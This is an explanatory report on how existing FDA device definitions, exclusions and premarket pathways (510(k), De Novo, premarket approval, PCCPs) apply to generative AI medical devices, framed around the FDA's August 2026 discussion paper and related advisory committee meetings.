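# How existing FDA device pathways fit generative AI: the August 2026 consultation

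## What did the FDA ask in August 2026, and how does it regulate devices now?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Software can be a medical device, and developers have begun to build health software on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which produces new text, images or other content on request. On August 18, 2026, the FDA opened a public consultation on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The agency took comments on its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, until October 19 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

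The paper comes from the Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). In the FDA press release, CDRH director Michelle Tarver described the consultation as the launch of "a transparent process to inform the development of an approach" to these devices. Officials also tied it to a Trump administration priority, using AI to bring innovative medical products to market faster.

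The FDA asked the public 26 numbered questions and let commenters answer as few as they liked. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the questions into five subjects. One is how to assess risk, for which the FDA sketches a grid that rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Another is evaluation before sale, where the agency is considering a "competency-based" approach loosely modeled on how clinicians earn credentials. The other three are monitoring after sale, confidential files that developers of the underlying AI models could submit to the FDA, and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own.

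The FDA's web page for the paper describes it as a basis for discussion and neither draft nor final guidance. Guidance documents explain how the agency reads the law and what evidence it expects. The paper does not propose or make a policy change, and companies should not take it as a statement of the evidence the FDA will want in future applications. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such applications, notes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a trade roundup still labeled the paper draft guidance on the day it appeared.

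The FDA also takes no position on whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes or would need new powers from Congress. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, treats the need for legislation as an open question. In Lenz's rough division, the ideas on design, development and premarket review appear to fit existing processes, while the ideas on control after sale may require new authority. The consultation does not change the law or the routes to market for a company submitting a device now.

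### What counts as a device, and how the classes work

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing one. This intended use largely determines whether the FDA can regulate the product. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for outside advisers, explains that the agency can infer intended use from a company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Congress has excluded some software functions, such as those for running a hospital's administration or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to any disease. The FDA writes in the discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices,"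 so using generative AI neither makes a product a device nor exempts it from regulation.

The FDA assigns each device to one of three classes, with more control in each higher class. Class I is for the lowest-risk devices. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and malfunctions, and keeping a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product). Most can start selling without any review. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls for a particular type of device. FDA staff suggested in 2024 that special controls for a generative AI device might include monitoring its performance after sale, or giving notice when it does not perform as intended. Class III is for high-risk devices. In all three classes, the FDA seeks what the law calls a reasonable assurance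 of safety and effectiveness.

### The routes to market

Under the **510(k)**, the FDA's largest premarket program, the applicant picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Reviewers check that the two have the same intended use, then compare their technology. If a technological difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the new device cannot be cleared through a 510(k). Otherwise, the applicant can rely on what the FDA already knows about the predicate, which makes the route quicker and cheaper for products that improve a little on older ones.

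**De Novo** is the route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The applicant asks the FDA to classify a new type of device and must show that general controls, with special controls where necessary, are enough to keep it safe and effective. If the agency agrees, it creates the classification, and other companies can use the first device as a predicate for their own.

**Premarket approval (PMA)** is the most demanding route, and the FDA uses it for high-risk devices. The applicant cannot rely on a predicate and must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself. This evidence normally includes clinical studies.

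A **predetermined change control plan (PCCP)** is an attachment to an application rather than a separate route. A maker that significantly alters an authorized device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA, which is awkward for software that makers revise often. In a PCCP, the maker specifies certain changes in advance and explains how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Arnold & Porter reports that, in the discussion paper, the FDA names PCCPs as one potential way to handle certain anticipated changes to generative AI devices.

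### What generative AI changes

By November 2024 the FDA had authorized nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, none of them generative, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Most AI devices then in use were for radiology. A typical one might outline an organ on a scan or flag a suspicious spot, and it will generally return the same result if given the same scan twice.

Developers of generative AI, by contrast, train a model on a very large body of text, images or other data so that it can produce new material resembling that data. The model's output is probabilistic, so its answer can change when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. Some answers are convincing but false, and these are called hallucinations or confabulations.

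A foundation model is a generative model broad enough to serve many purposes. FDA staff gave the example of one foundation model underlying both a tool that identifies tumor tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. The company that sells the device usually did not build the foundation model, and it may struggle to learn how the developer trained the model or on what data. The developer often cannot give a complete answer, because the training data are too large for anyone to know everything in them.

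### What the FDA signaled, in its own words

The part of the discussion paper most relevant to the existing system is about testing. CDRH wrote that evaluation approaches for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for generative AI devices, as quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency explained that evaluation has traditionally meant extensive testing on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, and that the range of both may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. For example, a company can test software that looks for lung nodules on a few thousand chest scans and count its correct and incorrect results, but it can't collect a comparable sample of everything a patient might type into a chatbot.

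In this passage, the FDA discusses methods of evaluation and leaves the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval pathways unchanged. Eglovitch introduces it more broadly, as a statement that the regulatory approach for software in devices may not work for generative AI.

The FDA's paper cites two recent studies that conclude generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device frameworks to evaluate effectively. The studies propose regulating it through something like medical training, licensing exams and supervised practice. The FDA borrows the analogy with clinicians for its own competency-based approach, but it proposes to adapt the idea to device law. Its citation of the studies does not mean it accepts their conclusion about current device frameworks.

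Lawyers who have analyzed the paper see much of it as a continuation of existing practice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA does not seem to intend a distinct standard of evidence for generative AI, and that its proposed methods correspond to familiar ones such as performance testing and clinical validation, though applying them may be hard. Lenz says more bluntly that the two parts of the competency-based approach "essentially describe verification and validation," which device makers already do. On this reading, which fits the quoted wording best, the FDA has signaled that it may need different tests but has declined to address whether it also needs different law.

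### Where the call for "new frameworks" came from

*FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the insurance company Medmarc, attributes a broader version of the signal to a different source, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. At its November 2024 meeting, Medmarc writes, the committee suggested that the agency may need "new strategies and new regulatory frameworks" to oversee several types of risk, including those related to the ethics of using generative AI and the usability of the devices. Medmarc also reports that the committee wanted developers to give the FDA hallucination rates and estimates of the uncertainty in an algorithm's output.

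The committee is a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the FDA. Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and the chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired its first meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024. Most members came from universities and health systems, and Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic represented industry. According to the FDA transcript, Bhatt said in her opening remarks that members would discuss how generative AI may affect the safety and effectiveness of devices, and make recommendations on evaluation before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale.

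Medmarc is right about the two specific requests. *Generative AI* (Craven, 2024), a report on the first day, lists uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model among the things members wanted in a premarket submission. Members also wanted to know the intended patients and setting, how the developers built the model, and whether its results are bounded or unbounded. The report also lists hallucination rates as an important consideration, along with the device's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) on its particular tasks.

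Nina Kottler of the practice Radiology Partners gave an example of such a rate at the meeting. She described a generative tool, not regulated as a device, that reads a radiologist's findings and drafts the summary at the end of the report. A panel of the practice's radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, against 1% of the final versions that a radiologist had edited, MedTech Dive reported. In one case, the findings mentioned a femur without specifying which leg, and the draft wrongly put it on the right. Kottler did not think the tool should run unsupervised, but she doubted that radiologists could stay alert on every exam when only about one draft in twenty had such an error.

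The call for new frameworks is harder to confirm. Craven reports no such recommendation from the first day. He reports instead that some members questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist at Washington University, argued that the statutes let clinicians decide how to use a product once the agency has found it safe and effective. Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health came closest to addressing pathways. He asked whether generative products should have to be more accurate than older AI products if they are riskier and reach the market through substantial equivalence. On the second day, the committee discussed monitoring after sale. Miller warned against piling up conflicting requirements and suggested starting from existing monitoring rules, according to RAPS, the professional society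 for regulatory affairs.

FDA staff had expressed much the same idea before the committee met. Their 2024 briefing said that the agency "will need new evaluation strategies" to understand generative AI in devices, and that it was committed to working within its current authorities "as well as exploring options that may require new authorities." In *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA*, published three weeks before the meeting, DiAngelo (2024) took the agency's papers as a warning that its framework might not accommodate the technology. After the meeting, the law firm Jones Day saw a potential need for further regulatory measures in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024), but that was the firm's inference, not a committee recommendation. Medmarc quotes no committee member, so its sentence is best read as a paraphrase.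 The FDA's own words are in the staff briefing.

Staff qualified those words by saying they expected devices with new intended uses to go through existing pathways, such as De Novo or premarket approval. They thought the evidence, and the agency's ways of evaluating it, would have to be new. The 2026 paper keeps that position but states it more cautiously, with "may not be appropriate" where staff had earlier written "will need."

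### From the committee to the discussion paper

The committee met again on November 6, 2025, this time to discuss digital mental health devices. FDA staff prepared *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) for the meeting and attached the 2024 recommendations as an appendix. The paper focuses on "AI therapists," chatbots that offer therapy and sometimes diagnosis, with or without a clinician's oversight. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, all without AI. Staff asked the advisers to consider devices that keep a human in the loop separately from devices that work autonomously, and this distinction became one axis of the 2026 risk grid.

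This time the agency discussed regulation as well as test methods. Staff wrote that "regulatory approaches will need to accommodate these challenges." According to a summary of the meeting on Mondaq, the FDA acknowledged that it is hard to apply premarket and postmarket processes for static devices to AI that evolves quickly.

Innolitics reports that the FDA cites the 2024 meeting as the discussion paper's origin. The consultancy has an interest in this account, since its author spoke at that meeting and now claims some credit for the paper, but the agendas support it. The committee's three topics in 2024 correspond to the first three subjects of the 2026 questions. The fourth subject, information about foundation models, also goes back to 2024, when the FDA asked the committee what it should know about a device if the underlying model will change and little information is available about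 its training data. Agentic AI is the main addition.

The paper came out twenty-one months after the first meeting, and many stakeholders had expected draft guidance by then, according to Covington. Based on the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, the firm concludes that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance documents followed years later. One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and an administration that wants AI products on the market sooner may push the agency to move faster. But the agency has also called its effort preliminary, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the first news report on the paper.

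The FDA authorized the first PCCPs as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so and before it had formalized the process in guidance. Companies therefore learned what the agency would accept by watching which plans it authorized. If generative AI goes the same way, device makers will learn more from the first few authorizations than from the discussion paper.

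After the docket closed, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on November 3 that the FDA had received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device companies. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the total above 500. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that the agency intends its paper to "inform the development of future guidance," but she did not give a date.

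## When does a generative AI product count as a medical device?

The 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes apply only to devices, so a company first has to work out whether its product is one. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, that depends on whether the product is intended for a medical use. Section 520(o), which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, excludes some kinds of software from the definition. A company can sell a product that isn't a device without going to the FDA, even if it runs on the same model as a regulated device.

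FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists five exclusions, two of which matter most for generative AI. One covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The other covers some clinical decision support software, which helps health care professionals decide how to care for a patient. The remaining three cover hospital administration software, electronic medical records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays data from devices.

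The law applies to each function of a product separately. *FDA Oversight*, a brief by Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) for the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. The tool would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software also suggested a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that function as a device.

Some products are legally devices, but the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against them. This policy, called enforcement discretion, gives a company less security than an exclusion because the FDA can withdraw it by revising a guidance document. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded decision support software back under device law only by giving notice, taking comments and issuing a final order.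 The order must find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The four criteria for decision support

Decision support software has to meet all four of the criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) to be excluded. They concern what the maker intends the software to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
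2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

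The first two criteria divide software by the data it uses. A radiologist's written report is medical information, while the scan it describes is an image. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, but the FDA treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A language model that reads only the text in a patient's chart can therefore qualify for the exclusion, but one that also interprets the scans can't.

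Software for the public cannot meet the third criterion. The FDA states in the guidance that functions giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. To meet the criterion, software for professionals may list and rank options, but it may not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.

The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. The software should also show which facts about the patient it relied on and which were missing. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, is stronger when people have to act fast.

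### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 version of this guidance on January 6, 2026, and made a minor correction on January 29. Critics said the FDA had interpreted the exclusion too narrowly in the 2022 version. Sandalow and colleagues report that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb warned that version might discourage developers from building low-risk AI into electronic health records.

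The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that a tool offering one specific answer, rather than a list of options, was a device. It has now dropped that language and intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool otherwise meets the criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change significant but "a bit confusing," because a specific output still fails the third criterion and the tool is therefore still legally a device.

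One of the FDA's new examples closely resembles the radiology tool that Nina Kottler described to the advisory committee in 2024. The software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, and the radiologist reviews and finalizes it. The FDA would not oversee this software. It would oversee the same software if it analyzed the image itself, or if it used information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources." A developer can meet this sourcing requirement if it applies only to the guidelines the tool consults, but few could if it also applies to everything the underlying model learned from.

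The FDA also deleted a line about time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but it still lists as a device any software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. That listing supports the consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, which rejects some readers' conclusion that the deletion means emergency tools could now qualify for the exclusion.

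For generative AI, the revision mainly helps tools that draft or suggest something for a clinician who has time to check it. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) similarly concludes that the FDA kept many of its policies and did not fundamentally shift toward deregulation.

### Wellness products

The statute excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a medical device. But a wellness product may be a device if it also relates to reducing the risk or impact of a chronic disease, according to the FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, part of an online guide for developers. For many of these products, the FDA relies on enforcement discretion instead of the exclusion. Its general wellness policy, which it also revised on January 6, 2026, applies to low-risk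 products that are only for general wellness.

The revision mostly concerns wearables. The FDA now extends the policy to noninvasive products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the outputs must be for wellness only, must not create a safety risk and must not substitute for an FDA-authorized device.

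A company can lose this protection through its marketing. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, alleging that it had marketed a blood pressure feature without the required authorization. According to the National Law Review, the agency cited WHOOP's description of daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights. The 2026 policy is more lenient on blood pressure features, but companies still need to limit their claims to wellness.

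In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to analyze users' data and give them personalized wellness recommendations. The company said this did not require a premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. The feature's status most likely depends on its wellness purpose. The decision support exclusion is unlikely to apply, since the advice goes to consumers rather than clinicians. A more medical purpose would change the feature's status. The FDA lists as devices both software that checks a glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes for possible low blood sugar and notifies a clinician, and software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose.

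### One question, three products

Suppose someone asks, "A 60-year-old has had a cough and a fever for five days. What could it be, and what should happen next?" Three products built on the same language model could all reply that pneumonia is one possibility and that a doctor should examine the patient, but their legal status would still differ.

| Product | Likely status | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
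| General chatbot, sold without medical claims | Not treated as a device at present | The maker does not claim a medical purpose |
| Hospital tool that lists possible causes and next steps for clinicians | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | A clinician can check the basis for each suggestion |
| Product sold to tell patients how urgently they need care | Device | The maker claims a medical purpose, and the users are patients |

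The hospital tool has a medical purpose, so it is a device unless the exclusion applies. It closely matches one of the FDA's examples, software that lists diagnostic and treatment options, based on clinical guidelines, for adults with pneumonia symptoms. If the tool named only pneumonia because every other diagnosis was highly improbable, it would be a device under enforcement discretion. If it also read a chest X-ray or diagnosed the illness from a cough recording, it would be a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

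The triage product cannot use the decision support exclusion, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against patient software it considers low risk. The product could still count as a device if it were sold to hospitals. If an algorithm uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center, for example, the FDA considers it a device because its output is specific and time-critical.

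### Chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use

The chatbot's status is the least settled of the three because people disagree about what shows a maker's intention. The dispute has centered on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask for help understanding test results or preparing for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

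In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Harvard center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue that this disclaimer does not settle whether a product is a medical device. Besides a product's claims and design, the FDA may consider what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT health questions. Martin and Peile reason that if the company has not built in guardrails to stop people from seeking a diagnosis, it has made a deliberate design choice, and diagnosis is part of the intended use.

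They are right that a disclaimer is not conclusive, but their inference of intent from missing guardrails is weaker. A company can foresee a use, and even tolerate it, without intending it. Read broadly, their argument would make a search engine a medical device. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI designed around medical records, than for a general assistant that answers a question about a cough.

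The FDA has shown little interest in testing the argument. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, discussed tools that are "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google." He said the agency was "not going to outrun that lion" and would not shut such a tool down over one inaccurate result, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. These remarks describe how the agency meant to use its resources. They do not create a legal exemption or settle when a chatbot has gone beyond providing information.

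Others want the FDA to do more. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. At the advisory committee's 2025 meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Agnew also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health.

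The FDA could act on some of these concerns under current law, for instance by treating a product's claim to be a therapist as evidence of intended use. Gil Abinader's proposal would also cover chatbots with no medical purpose, which would probably take an act of Congress because the device definition depends on one.

### When information turns into advice

A maker's stated purpose can also differ from what its product does in a long conversation. Someone might begin by asking what pneumonia is, then describe their own symptoms, and end by asking whether they can wait until Monday to see a doctor. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA raises this problem in the discussion paper. The agency suggests that information may fall on a continuum from "non-directive" to "action-directing", and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's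 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency also acknowledges that adding a phrase such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could keep a model's output within the limits of non-device decision support. Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the design in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 simulated cases in which a clinician enters medical information, asks for advice, and then asks for more as the patient's condition changes. The prompts included one or several examples of responses that would count as non-device decision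 support under FDA guidance. Because the models' answers vary, the researchers ran every combination of inputs five times and measured the share of answers that met their criteria.

Both models gave device-like advice in many clinical settings despite the examples, most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which is a job for a trained clinician.

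The study is good evidence that prompting alone did not keep these models within the exclusion. It can't show how often current models would fall outside it, since newer models have replaced both of those tested. The study also applied the guidance in force before January 2026. Under the revised guidance, some single recommendations to clinicians might fall under enforcement discretion, though that discretion does not extend to emergencies. Finally, the study classified what the models wrote, whereas a product's legal status depends on what its maker intended. A device-like answer does not by itself make a chatbot a device, but a company that knows its product keeps giving such answers will find it harder to argue that it never intended them.

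Weissman suggests either developing better ways to keep a model's output within its authorized use or creating a new kind of authorization for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to a specific medical use. Weissman thinks the second might be easier, but adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of uses. Another suggestion is to regulate models differently depending on whether clinicians or bystanders use them, since much of the emergency advice in the study was suitable for a bystander.

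### Can a clinician check the basis of an answer?

A hospital tool that stays on topic can still fail the fourth criterion. The FDA gives the example of software that reads a patient's records and latest mammogram report and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to review it. The FDA still considers the software a device because the clinician cannot tell what information it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on data independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

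Generative tools are prone to the same problems because a company often knows little about the foundation model it builds on. The company may be unable to explain why the model recommended one test over another. The model can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation may be fluent and still wrong.

Developers can reduce the problem by having the tool cite the guideline and patient details behind each suggestion, so that a clinician can check it. The FDA's examples of excluded software work in much this way, and the agency accepts other approaches if they allow independent review. But the examples also include a description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, which a citation does not provide. The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarize, but does not specify how much a company must disclose about a foundation model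 it did not build.

Weissman questions the criterion, arguing that the FDA has not clearly defined a time-critical emergency or what it means to understand the basis for a recommendation. Weissman also argues that some of the agency's assumptions about how clinicians review advice lack evidence. Studies of clinicians using these tools could show whether they check the sources when they have time.

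### What the consultation leaves open

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper does not settle any of this. Covington objects that the paper's two-axis risk framework does not address whether a function is a device, which the firm calls a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may not be a focus of its device oversight, but it does not identify the features that would determine whether a function is a focus.

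The objection is fair, though the FDA had just revised its decision support and wellness policies in January, and the paper leaves both in place. Developers lack an explanation of how those policies apply to open-ended conversations. The FDA comes closest to giving one when it considers whether a user knows enough medicine to judge an output. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency remarks that this seems consistent with the independent-review criterion, but the firm cautions that the risk framework and the exclusion do not match exactly.

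The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, asked the FDA in its October 19 comment to decide whether each function is a device, including under the section 520(o) exclusions, before applying any risk framework. It also asked the agency to clarify that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting is enough to determine whether a function is a device. The Chamber's members stand to gain from a narrow definition, but the order it proposes follows from the statute. An excluded function does not become a device because of a high risk score unless it also meets one of the statute's exceptions. The FDA would still face the harder cases, because applying the exclusions requires deciding whether a chatbot's answer is information or a directive.

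For now, many companies try to stay outside FDA regulation through their choice of products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," focusing on administrative work or on following up on established guidelines. Companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what it will require, Levy Friedman said, and "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Sandalow and colleagues describe developers using the same strategy when they avoid medical claims or present their products as wellness tools, and warn that consumers may not realize the FDA has never reviewed these products.

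## Which premarket pathway could a generative AI device take?

Once a company has a product that the FDA intends to oversee as a device, it needs a route to market. Under section 513(f)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a new type of device starts in class III, the class that needs premarket approval, even if it poses little risk. A company can avoid that by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one in a lower class, or by persuading the FDA to classify it lower through De Novo. The legal questions come in this order:

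| Question | Legal basis | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a legally marketed device have the same intended use? | Section 513(i) | Compare the technology | De Novo or premarket approval |
| Do the technological differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Section 513(i) | De Novo or premarket approval | 510(k), with data showing the device is as safe and effective as the predicate |
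| Can general and special controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness? | Sections 513(a)(1) and 513(f)(2) | De Novo, into class I or II | Premarket approval under section 515 |

### Finding a predicate

In a 510(k), reviewers judge the intended use from the labeling the company proposes. A company can therefore claim one narrow use for a product whose model could do many other things. If the FDA thinks people are likely to use the product for something else and that this use could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use in the labeling.

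Narrow labeling helps less if the product doesn't stay within it. The FDA's November 2024 briefing gives the example of a generative tool that is meant to summarize a patient's visit but may hallucinate a diagnosis nobody raised. Staff wrote that companies will have to demonstrate the bounds of the intended use, and that a device may be hard to classify if those bounds are unclear. They wanted to know what prompts the developers had built in, what users could ask the tool to do, and how the company had adapted the foundation model to its task.

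The briefing also lists new intended uses that generative AI might introduce, including diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, more automation, and care delivered directly to patients with little or no oversight from a clinician. The list shows where FDA staff expected the 510(k) pathway to stop being available, but it is not a rule, and a more automated device does not always have a new intended use.

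Companies that make radiology software have the most predicates to choose from. *Narrow vs Generative AI*, Dreyer's slides for the 2024 advisory committee meeting, counts about 900 AI devices for medical imaging. The FDA sorts such software into device types, each with its own regulation. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, one type covers software that helps radiologists diagnose lesions that may be cancerous, and another covers medical image analyzers.

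### Comparing the technology

If the intended use is the same, reviewers compare the device's technology with the predicate's. The FDA's 2014 guidance *The 510(k) Program* describes a different question of safety and effectiveness as one that did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device.

For example, reviewers can ask the same questions about a new lung nodule detector as about an old one: how many nodules it misses and how many false alarms it gives. If the new detector also writes a paragraph about each nodule, they have to ask whether the paragraph is true, which they didn't have to ask about the old one.

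In 2024, FDA staff applied this test to a hypothetical generative AI device with the same intended use as a predicate that does not use generative AI. They thought the agency could likely find that the device's technology differed from the predicate's and that the differences raised different questions. That finding would rule out a 510(k), even if the company copied the predicate's claims word for word.

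This is the FDA's clearest statement on whether generative devices can use the 510(k), but it is a prediction about a hypothetical case and does not bind the agency. It also assumes a non-generative predicate. Once the FDA has authorized one generative device, later applicants may be able to use it as their predicate, and the technology may no longer raise new questions. Innolitics notes that the FDA has since cleared UpDoc, a narrow, clinician-supervised product with a language model, through a 510(k).

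A second clearance, in September 2026, shows that a device built from a foundation model can get a 510(k). Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay software, which DeepHealth derived from a foundation model trained on a large number of chest X-rays. The software helps radiologists detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs. Older software also does this, so the clearance is weaker evidence about generative AI. Under the FDA's 2024 briefing, a device is generative only if generative methods are integral to its output or functionality, and a company can adapt a foundation model to a task that doesn't involve generating text or images.

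### De Novo or premarket approval?

Without a 510(k), a device's route depends on whether general and special controls are enough. Under section 513(a)(1), a device belongs in class III if it supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and there is not enough information to show that these controls would work. A device that could cause serious harm can still be class II if special controls can manage the risk.

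Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI (DEN250007)*, a copy of an FDA record, describes a device that took the De Novo route. The software uses machine learning to analyze ultrasound images and predict when a pregnant woman will deliver. The FDA granted the De Novo request on February 11, 2026, put the software in class II, and gave it its own regulation, 21 CFR 892.8200.

The FDA also used De Novo in 2018 to authorize IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of image and has only a few possible outputs, so the FDA could write specific controls for it. The agency would find it much harder to write such controls for a chatbot that can discuss any symptom.

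The FDA briefing suggests that the maker of a generative device could reduce its risk by governing how the model is used, giving users a way to report safety problems, and evaluating the device's performance in practice. Staff also reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had not authorized any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one that keeps learning while in use. The briefing's glossary defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. Many generative models fit neither definition, because a company can freeze the model so that it stops learning, but its answers to the same input can still vary. The FDA's experience with locked devices therefore doesn't fully apply to a frozen generative model.

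The briefing does not place generative AI in class III as a technology. Premarket approval would be for devices whose risks the FDA could not manage through general and special controls. It would not solve the problem of an undefined product, because the applicant must still show that the device is safe and effective for its claimed uses.

### A tool that drafts chest X-ray reports

A company might make software that reads a chest X-ray and drafts a report for a radiologist to edit and sign. The company could argue that cleared products also help radiologists interpret chest X-rays, and that the radiologist still makes the final decision. If the FDA accepted this general description, the software would have the same intended use as the cleared products.

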